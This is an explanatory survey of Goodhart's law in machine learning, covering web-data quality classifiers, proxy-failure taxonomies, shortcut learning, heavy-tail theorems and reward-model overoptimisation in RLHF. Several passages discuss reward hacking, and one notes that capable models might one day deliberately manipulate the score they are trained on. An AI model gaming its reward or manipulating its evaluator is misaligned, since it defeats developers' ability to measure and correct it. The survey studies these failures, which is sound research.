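# Goodhart's law in machine learning: how models trained on large, low-quality datasets score well without the property the score stands for

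## What a proxy measure is and how it can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and it applies to machine learning because almost every step in building a model involves trying to raise or lower some number. Developers may want text that teaches a model well, a model that answers questions correctly, or code that runs faster in use. A computer cannot optimise these goals directly, so developers pick a quantity they can compute, such as the share of test questions a model gets right, and improve that instead. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, treat every metric as only a proxy for something people care about.

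The *target* is the property people want, and the *proxy* is the measurable quantity they use in its place. The two can agree well enough in casual use but diverge when someone optimizes heavily for the proxy. A model can also score well on the available data by using a feature that only resembles the one its designers intended.

### The quality score of a web page

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Its developers want to keep the pages that teach the model something and drop the rest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers start with a huge web crawl and a small reference set of documents they trust, such as Wikipedia articles or curated answers to questions. A program turns each document into a list of numbers (384 in these experiments),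 so that similar documents get similar lists. The developers then train a simple statistical classifier on equal samples of the two collections to tell them apart. The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the reference set. The developers rank the crawl by this score and keep the top fraction, *k*.

Here the target is how much a page improves the model that learns from it, and the proxy is the page's score. The *discrepancy* is the proxy minus the target, though nobody has a common scale for the two, so the subtraction is only figurative outside a mathematical model. The discrepancy is large and positive for a tidy, encyclopaedic page full of errors, and negative for a messy forum thread that explains a proof correctly. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the procedure favours high proxy values. A filter that keeps only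 the top 1% of the crawl applies much more pressure than one that keeps half.

Developers rely on such scores because the datasets are too large for people to read. RedPajama-V2, the web collection that Nait Saada and colleagues filtered, holds 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One person reading 300 tokens a minute nonstop would need about 200,000 years to read it. *Low-quality data* are data collected at roughly this scale with little checking, and are mislabelled, duplicated, off-topic, badly formatted or unevenly sampled. The term describes the collection as a whole, since the same crawl also contains excellent pages.

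Large training datasets tend to be low quality because carefully edited sources contain too little text to train a large model. To collect trillions of tokens, developers must take almost whatever the web offers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, contrast this with the much smaller sets of example instructions used later in training, which people filter heavily and sometimes check by hand. Web text at full scale is to some degree impossible to verify, so developers use an automatic score in place of human judgement.

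In a second common version of the method, an LLM grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running the LLM over the whole crawl would cost too much, so a far smaller model learns to reproduce its grades and scores the remaining pages. The three models of this kind that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined have about 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each and can take in 512 tokens at a time. The small model's score imitates an LLM's opinion of a page's educational value, which is itself a substitute for the page's usefulness for training. Each of these substitutions can add its own discrepancy.

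### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by steering monetary quantities that had had a stable relationship with it. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, in most cases the relationship broke down once the bank made the quantity a target. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded, half-jokingly, that any regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

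The best-known wording came later, in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's account of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's sentence, which concerned a statistical relationship between two quantities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile formulated a similar law about social indicators, which says that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school testing, where teaching aimed at the score makes the score a less reliable measure and the education worse. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently.

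Taken literally, Strathern's version overstates the case. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) reviewed examples from economics, ecology and neuroscience and found that proxies often fail only partly, diverging from the goal but remaining somewhat useful. They argue that optimising an imperfect proxy always creates pressure towards divergence, which other forces in the system may hold in check. Whether a given proxy has failed, and by how much, therefore has to be measured case by case.

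### Where the pressure enters machine learning

The most intense pressure on a proxy comes from training itself. Nearly all current neural networks are trained by *gradient descent*, in which a program computes a *loss*, a number for how wrong the model's outputs are. The program works out how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning is by definition a process in which the measure is the target. The loss is also a proxy, since for an LLM it measures how well the model predicts the next token, while users want helpful answers.

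Filtering applies pressure before training begins, through the choice of *k*. Developers add more later when they train several variants of a model and keep the one that does best on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Research adds pressure most slowly, as researchers publish the methods that raise a well-known benchmark score and abandon those that do not. Over some years, the whole field searches for whatever raises the score, even if no single team searches very hard.

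Most designers of data filters, including Nait Saada and colleagues, judge a filter by how well models trained on its output score on standard benchmarks. A flaw in a benchmark can therefore affect which pages later models are trained on.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name. In its model, a regulator (whoever uses the measure) wants states of the world with a high goal value *G* but can observe only a metric *M*. The regulator accepts states where *M* ≥ *c*, and raising the threshold *c* selects more strongly for high *M*. In a web filter, the states are pages and *c* is the cut-off score.

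*Regressional* failure requires only that the measure be inexact. Write the metric as the goal plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise.

A high *M* usually comes from both a high *G* and lucky noise, so selecting for high *M* also selects for luck. If goal and noise are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, luck accounts on average for half of any high score, so pages that score 4 have a mean true value of 2. The same thing happens when a team trains fifty variants of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a test. The winner is probably one of the better variants, but part of its lead was luck on those particular questions, so it will tend to score lower on a fresh test.

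*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant on which the paper builds, describes this as the mildest of the four kinds. The highest-scoring option is still expected to be the best, but its score is too high. A second measure with independent errors will correct the score, which is why developers set test data aside. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this may not be a case of Goodhart's law, since it only restates the error in any imperfect correlation, whereas the law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant put it first because no choice of measure avoids it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. It stays weak when they are normally distributed, but frequent extreme errors can make the highest scorers worse on the goal.

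*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the correlation was observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The measure may be a simplification that holds only over the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Automatic essay graders, for example, base their scores largely on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. These are plausible signs of skill in ordinary student essays, but Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words also scores well.

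*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a small mathematical example in which selecting harder for a high proxy value can lower the target. The proxy and target are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve, with every point outside a large circle around the origin removed. Some points are drawn at random, and the one with the highest proxy value is kept. As the number of draws increases, both values of the chosen point rise at first. With enough draws, the chosen point approaches the place on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest and the target is zero, because the edge now determines the target value more than the correlation does. The stretch in which the proxy still rises while the target falls is called *overoptimisation*.

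*Causal* failure happens when the proxy is changed in a way that doesn't affect the target. The two may be correlated because the target influences the proxy, or because something else influences both. In either case, raising the proxy directly doesn't raise the target. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. All three quality classifiers they tested gave the rewritten versions higher average scores, though the rewriting will have introduced some errors.

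According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, one can recognise this variant because it disappears when people only pick among existing cases by their proxy values. A filter that only ranks existing pages is therefore safe from it until someone starts producing pages with the filter in mind.

In *adversarial* failure, other parties learn what the measure is and exploit it for their own goals. They may use any of the previous mechanisms. Recommendation systems rank content by signs of popularity, and Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces that sell fake reviews and followers to people who want a higher rank. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious authors could restyle web pages to get them past a quality filter and into training data.

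The adversary might also be the model being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied models optimised against a learned score, set this possibility aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. It added that more capable systems might one day do so, and its results might then no longer hold.

Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original case, in which banks and traders responded to policy. The vocabulary reflects that origin, since people say that a model "games" a test or "hacks" its reward. Both verbs suggest cheating, but *gaming* means only that something raises the proxy without raising the target. John and colleagues argue more generally that the process needs no intention or awareness, only feedback based on the proxy and more than one way to score highly on it. If some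 web pages score well for their substance and others for their formatting, a filter based on the score will keep both. Gradient descent will likewise strengthen any internal feature that lowers the loss.

### Shortcuts

A proxy can also fail when the score is entirely correct on the data at hand. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

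Shape was the *intended feature*, the one the designers wanted the model to use. Location was a *shortcut*, an unintended feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails where that correlation breaks. The network could not have determined from the training pictures which of the two features the designers intended. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

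Shortcuts differ from *overfitting*, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new examples from the same source. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts, because developers usually create it by splitting one collection at random, which leaves the misleading correlation in both parts. Developers can tell whether a model relies on a shortcut only by testing it on data that differ systematically from that collection, such as photographs of cows on a beach for a model that has learned to look for grass.

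The harm can be serious before anyone makes that check. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. If most photographs of cows show grass, collecting ten times as many will produce a set that still mostly shows grass. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. Uneven sampling, a common defect in data gathered at scale, directly creates them.

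The two routes combine when a model that took a shortcut is used as the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human judges. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to score length, and selecting answers by its score will then produce longer answers that are no better. A quality classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set can fail in the same way, because an encyclopaedic tone may distinguish Wikipedia from the rest of the web as reliably as informative content does. The classifier would appear highly accurate on held-out pages, but a filter built on it would choose trillions of tokens partly by their tone.

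## Proofs and simulations of a proxy failing under pressure

Mathematical models of Goodhart's law usually split the proxy into two parts:

*M* = *G* + *X*,

where *M* is the proxy, *G* the target and *X* the discrepancy. Whether choosing items with a high *M* helps depends largely on how often very large discrepancies occur, as two small calculations show.

### Two kinds of error with the same correlation

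Suppose that *G* and *X* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum *M* then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution has a mean of about 2.67, so the top 1% of items by *M* average 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.77 on the proxy. Half of that average comes from luck, *X*, as in the regressional failure described earlier, so the same items average 1.88 on the target. Choosing by the score still works despite the luck, because a stricter cutoff yields better items on average.

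The errors could instead be rare and large, with a discrepancy of 10 for a random 1% of items and 0 for the rest. This might happen if a bug in a quality filter gave enormous scores to pages built from one template. The target still follows the standard normal distribution. These errors have almost the same variance as the normal ones (0.99 instead of 1), and the correlation between proxy and target across the whole population is 0.71 in both cases. A developer who checked only that correlation would think the two proxies were equally good.

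| Share of items kept | Normal errors: mean proxy | Normal errors: mean target | Rare errors: mean proxy | Rare errors: mean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 2.62 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 2.92 | 1.46 | 3.72 | 1.72 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 10.00 | about 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 11.75 | 1.75 |

With rare errors, the top 10% includes every faulty item. These make up a tenth of the selection and are average on the target, while the rest were selected because they score well on it. Selecting only the top 5% still raises the mean target a little. At 1%, the faulty items fill the entire selection, and the mean target drops to about 0, the same as picking at random. At 0.1%, only a tenth of the faulty items are selected. All faulty items have the same error, so ranking them by *M* also ranks them by *G*, and the selected tenth average 1.75 on the target.

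So harm from selection doesn't necessarily grow steadily with pressure. A developer who tried this filter at 10% and 0.1% would find it slightly better at the stricter setting and have no reason to suspect that it was useless at 1%.

### How the tail decides the outcome

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved how strong selection affects the correlation between *M* and *G* for several combinations of tails. They keep the top fraction α of items by *M* and track the correlation within that fraction as α shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. All but one of their theorems assume that the discrepancy is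 independent of the target.

When both parts of the score are normally distributed, the correlation among the selected items approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and the mean target keeps rising. The correlation weakens because the selected items' scores become more similar, and luck accounts for more of the small differences that remain.

The clearest weak case has a target *G* spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy with an exponential tail, in which each further unit of error is rarer by the same factor. Once the cut-off rises above 1, no item can pass on its target value alone, and raising the cut-off further removes the same proportion of items at every level of *G*. The mix of good and bad items stops changing, so the mean target stays flat while the proxy rises.

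The strong version occurs when the discrepancy, or error, follows a *power law*. Large errors are much more common in a power law than in an exponential or normal distribution, and errors above a given threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. If the probability density falls as the fifth power of the error's size, errors above *x* have a mean of 4/3 *x*. Suppose the cut-off score is 10. Items with a target value of 1 need an error of at least 9 to pass, and those that pass have a mean error of 12 and a mean score of 13. Items with a target value of 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass have a mean score of 13.3. Among the selected items, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. As selection tightens, the mean target value of the selected items rises, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

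If the target also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the target's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top items approaches 1, and the proxy improves as selection gets stricter. A heavier tail on the discrepancy eventually makes the correlation negative, but this can require extreme selection, about one item in four million in one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed. They have no proof for a log-normal discrepancy. Their numerical results for it show the target rising, falling and rising again, as in the rare-error example, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

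El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that keeping a fraction of the population smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target over the whole population. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe fraction would be about half, and safely keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule fits a bounded target with power-law errors and doesn't extend to proxies in general. Both worked examples above have a correlation of 0.71, which puts the threshold at about 1, so any selection would break the rule. Yet selection never does harm in the example with normal errors, and in the example with rare errors it does none until the fraction kept falls below about 5%.

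One of their theorems shows that when the errors depend on the target, strong selection can lower the mean target without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but extreme errors are more common among worse items, so strong selection favors the worst items.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that chooses content for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score used to choose an algorithm underestimated this drift by a factor of ten in one parameter, and its correlation with the user's actual satisfaction was 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best score gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best available gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as compelling evidence about practice, and the formula for satisfaction explains part of the gap. It gives near-perfect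 matches values up to a thousand times those for a miss of 0.1, which builds heavy tails into the simulation. They suggest more generally that deployed algorithms change the environment that produces their data, and that such feedback loops may create heavy-tailed discrepancies that no test on a fixed dataset would reveal.

### When the error depends on the target

The independence assumption is convenient but often false. A reward model may make its worst mistakes on answers that are bad in unusual ways. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption in two cases.

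In the first, target and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high cut-off *m*, the mean target of the selected items is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the first worked example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the discrepancy, so proxy and target are positively correlated before selection. Under this assumption, the mean target grows without limit whatever the covariance, even though the correlation among the selected items still approaches zero. They call this outcome *benign*. A positive covariance usually reduces the gain, because the discrepancy then accounts for more of each high score.

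The second case combines an exponential target with a power-law discrepancy whose large values occur mostly where the target is small. As the cut-off *m* rises, the mean target falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* describes how fast the tail thins out. A larger *b* makes extreme discrepancies rarer but makes the mean target fall faster. At a cut-off ten times the smallest possible discrepancy, the mean target is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4. In the independent cases, by contrast, thicker tails did more harm. The reversal shows that the tail's thickness isn't enough to predict the harm without knowing which items have the large discrepancies. It doesn't show that thinner tails are generally worse, because it comes from one deliberately constructed dependence.

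The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for selection that drives the target to its minimum. With independent power-law errors, the target only returns to its average, so they classify that case as weak.

### A geometric account from reinforcement learning

The models so far describe picking items from a fixed population. In reinforcement learning, a program instead improves its behaviour step by step to earn more reward, and a proxy can fail even without random errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this failure geometrically.

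A program's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space, and the achievable points form a convex shape with flat faces. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies that score better on it lie further in that direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the two reward functions disagree.

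A walker in a flat field with straight walls illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the true reward is the number of metres walked north, and the proxy is the metres north plus the metres east. The proxy rises fastest to the north-east, 45° from north, so a walker who follows it heads that way, and at first both rewards rise. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs two metres east for every metre south. Following the wall east still raises the proxy, by one unit for every two metres east and one metre south, so the walker follows it and the true reward starts to fall.

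No program can take an action more than all of the time, so training runs into limits on how often the program can take each action. Each time training reaches a new limit, it changes direction, and the true reward may begin to decline. These changes of direction get sharper as training continues, so more optimization pressure makes a decline more likely. A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a decline less likely.

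Karwowski and colleagues measure the effect with the *normalised drop height*. They scale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract the reward at full optimisation pressure from the highest reward reached during optimisation. A drop height of 0.2 means that training past the peak lowered the true reward by a fifth of its possible range.

The researchers computed the drop in true reward in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each world, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 results. In the rest, it was highest when the program optimised the proxy completely. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated worlds and rewards,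 so it doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice. It does show that the drop is common in simple settings that nobody designed to produce it.

All the rewards in these worlds are bounded and no item's score is an extreme outlier, so a thin tail offers no protection. The discrepancy is fixed at each point, and the optimiser can move steadily towards wherever it is largest.

#### Stopping early, and what it costs

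The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They track how much proxy reward each unit of movement gains, and stop once this rate falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Beyond that point, further movement would reduce the reward under at least one reward function within the permitted angle.

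In the field example, the proxy vector has length 1.41 and the angle is 45°, so the limit is 1. Walking north-east raises the proxy by 1.41 per metre. Following the wall would raise it by only 0.45 per metre, which is below the limit, so the rule stops the walker at the wall, just before the true reward would have fallen.

If the wall instead runs two metres north for every metre west, the proxy still rises by 0.45 per metre as the walker follows it north, and the rule again stops the walker. But here the true reward would have kept rising by 0.89 per metre. The rule uses only the proxy and a limit on the angle, so it cannot distinguish the two walls and has to be set for the worse one.

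In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If developers set θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the drop can be as large as it would be without early stopping. Choosing θ also requires some knowledge of the true reward, for instance from a limited number of expert judgements. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

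### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Measuring how well these scores agree with people's judgements throughout training would take an enormous number of human comparisons.

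In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise answers for a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

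The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training gradually updates the model using the proxy's scores.

For both methods they measured pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original way of answering and the optimised one. It is the average, over answers produced by the optimised method, of the logarithm of how much more likely that method is to produce them than the original model. Natural logarithms give a result in *nats*. For best-of-*n* they used the formula

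KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, so a typical chosen answer is roughly six times as likely under best-of-16 as under the original model. The divergence grows slowly with *n*, reaching about 6 nats at 1,000 answers and 10 nats at 60,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that later theoretical work treats the formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

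Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept improving. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline, and both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the formula puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000, which makes it more credible than a formula chosen after seeing all the data.

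Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines, and α and β mostly changed smoothly with reward model size. Enlarging the language model had little effect on overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The researchers also proved that if the gold score is normally distributed and the only error is independent normal noise, as in the first worked example, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. The decline they observed must therefore involve another kind of error, and they attribute most of it to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

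Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Many developers add a penalty on divergence to limit overoptimisation. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and it did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

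With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times brought no benefit. The researchers could not find a clean rule for how α and β in their formulas depend on the amount of data.

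The gold model is also a proxy for human judgment. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models but does not measure any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Two models of the same family may share mistakes that human judges would not make, so the decline could be steeper if people judged the outputs.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing rule for data. They repeated the gold-model design with a much larger judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the best gold score it reached at any *n*.

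This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, though the difference between the two logarithmic fits was statistically significant for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

Aouad and colleagues derived this form before fitting it. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove two limits on the average gain. A policy that diverges from the original by *K* nats can gain at most σ√(2*K*), whatever it knows. And *M* comparisons (*M* is now a number of comparisons) involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the policy has information about no more than these. The best of 2*M* normal draws exceeds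 the average by at most σ√(2 log 2*M*). The smaller limit applies, so the gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log *M*, *K*)).

The amount of divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more divergence than that can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The ceiling also rises slowly as data is added. If the gain followed the formula exactly, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by about 40%.

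The 2026 results support the earlier finding by showing that a simple model predicts the square-root growth with divergence that Gao and colleagues had observed. They don't settle whether the rule holds for human judges, because a model again supplied all the preferences. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already sampled, rather than training a language model against the proxies.

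#### Limits on divergence and heavy tails

How well a divergence limit works also depends on the tail of the reward distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from that model. If the heavy tail comes entirely from errors in the reward, these policies may be no more useful than the original model.

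Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose that answers scoring a million have a probability of one in a trillion under the original model. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers raises its average reward by 10 while diverging from the original model by less than 0.0002 nats, so a limit on divergence would hardly restrict it.

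The conclusion reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, gradually relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found a similar contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when they replaced the penalty with selection above a threshold, so the weakness isn't specific to KL divergence.

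*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare answers more common more heavily. It proves that the reward can then no longer grow without bound at a fixed divergence, provided that the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as a stretched exponential. Some heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws don't. The guarantee covers only the proxy score, not whether the answers get better.

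Optimising a reward model can do harm even without infinite tails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious component. It gives a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

#### Finding the peak

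For best-of-*n* and two related methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, the expected true reward has at most one peak as pressure increases. Its procedure, HedgeTune, finds the level of pressure beyond which the expected true reward stops rising. Unlike the rule of Karwowski and colleagues, HedgeTune needs no worst-case assumption about the true reward, but it requires a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Developers need these true scores only once, for calibration, but the level they find isn't guaranteed to suit a different model or different prompts.

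### Which tail a real proxy has

Applying the theorems to a reward model, quality classifier or benchmark requires knowing the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can know this in advance for general-purpose AI. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation is imperfect. The objective also fails to capture everything the developers want. Since nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, nobody can determine the tail of the discrepancy either. They regard a strong Goodhart's law as a "plausible default" and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting model capacity.

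Maier and colleagues base their argument on the theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi, and prove no new theorem. The weakest step is inferring that the discrepancy's tail is probably harmful because it is unknown. They hold that avoiding the strong form requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the target, which is a stricter condition than the theorems set. If both are normal and independent, and the discrepancy has ten times the target's standard deviation, extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the target. Only about 1% of any gain in the proxy is then real, but selecting harder still does no harm. If the errors are independent and follow a power law, hard selection returns the target to its average, and the target falls below average only if errors are concentrated on bad items. Their point about location is stronger, because the stopping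 rules described above all need some information about the target.

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were approximately normal, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results give no evidence that a policy could exploit a heavy tail while staying close to the chat model.

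However, these results are limited evidence. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about one-in-a-million events, and one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong cases began only at one in four million. The models are also small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real reward models meet the condition their reassuring theorems require, which is that errors are independent of the true value.

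The theorems depend on *X*, but the scores show only the distribution of *M*, so collecting more scores would not remove the main difficulty. In the rare-error example, a plot of the proxy would show a conspicuous cluster around 10, but it would look the same if those items were outstanding and the proxy had scored them correctly. Only direct measurements of the target can distinguish the two cases, and the choice of items to measure matters. A random sample of 100 items would contain one faulty score on average, while almost all the scores in a sample from the top 1% would be faulty.

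## Experiments that plant a misleading feature in the training data

When two features agree on every training example, as position and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons, a model that uses one can give the same outputs as a model that uses the other. The two models then have the same loss, so nobody can tell from the training error which feature the designers intended.

In most datasets, the misleading feature and the intended one disagree on some examples. A small calculation shows that even a few of these examples should be enough to distinguish the two.

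### Why a good learner would use the shape

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the animal, with grass for cows and sand for camels. The animal's shape is clear in 84% of the images, and in those it always gives the right answer. In the other 16%, the animal is too blurred or distant, so a model that uses only shape has to guess. Whether the shape is clear doesn't depend on the background.

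A model that uses only the shape is right on 92% of the images, which is the 84% where the shape is legible plus half of the remaining 16%. It could reach 99.2% by using the background on that 16%, where the background is right 95% of the time.

| Rule | Training images | Background uninformative | Only images with the wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape alone | 92% | 92% | 92% |
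| Shape, backed up by background | 99.2% | 92% | 84% |

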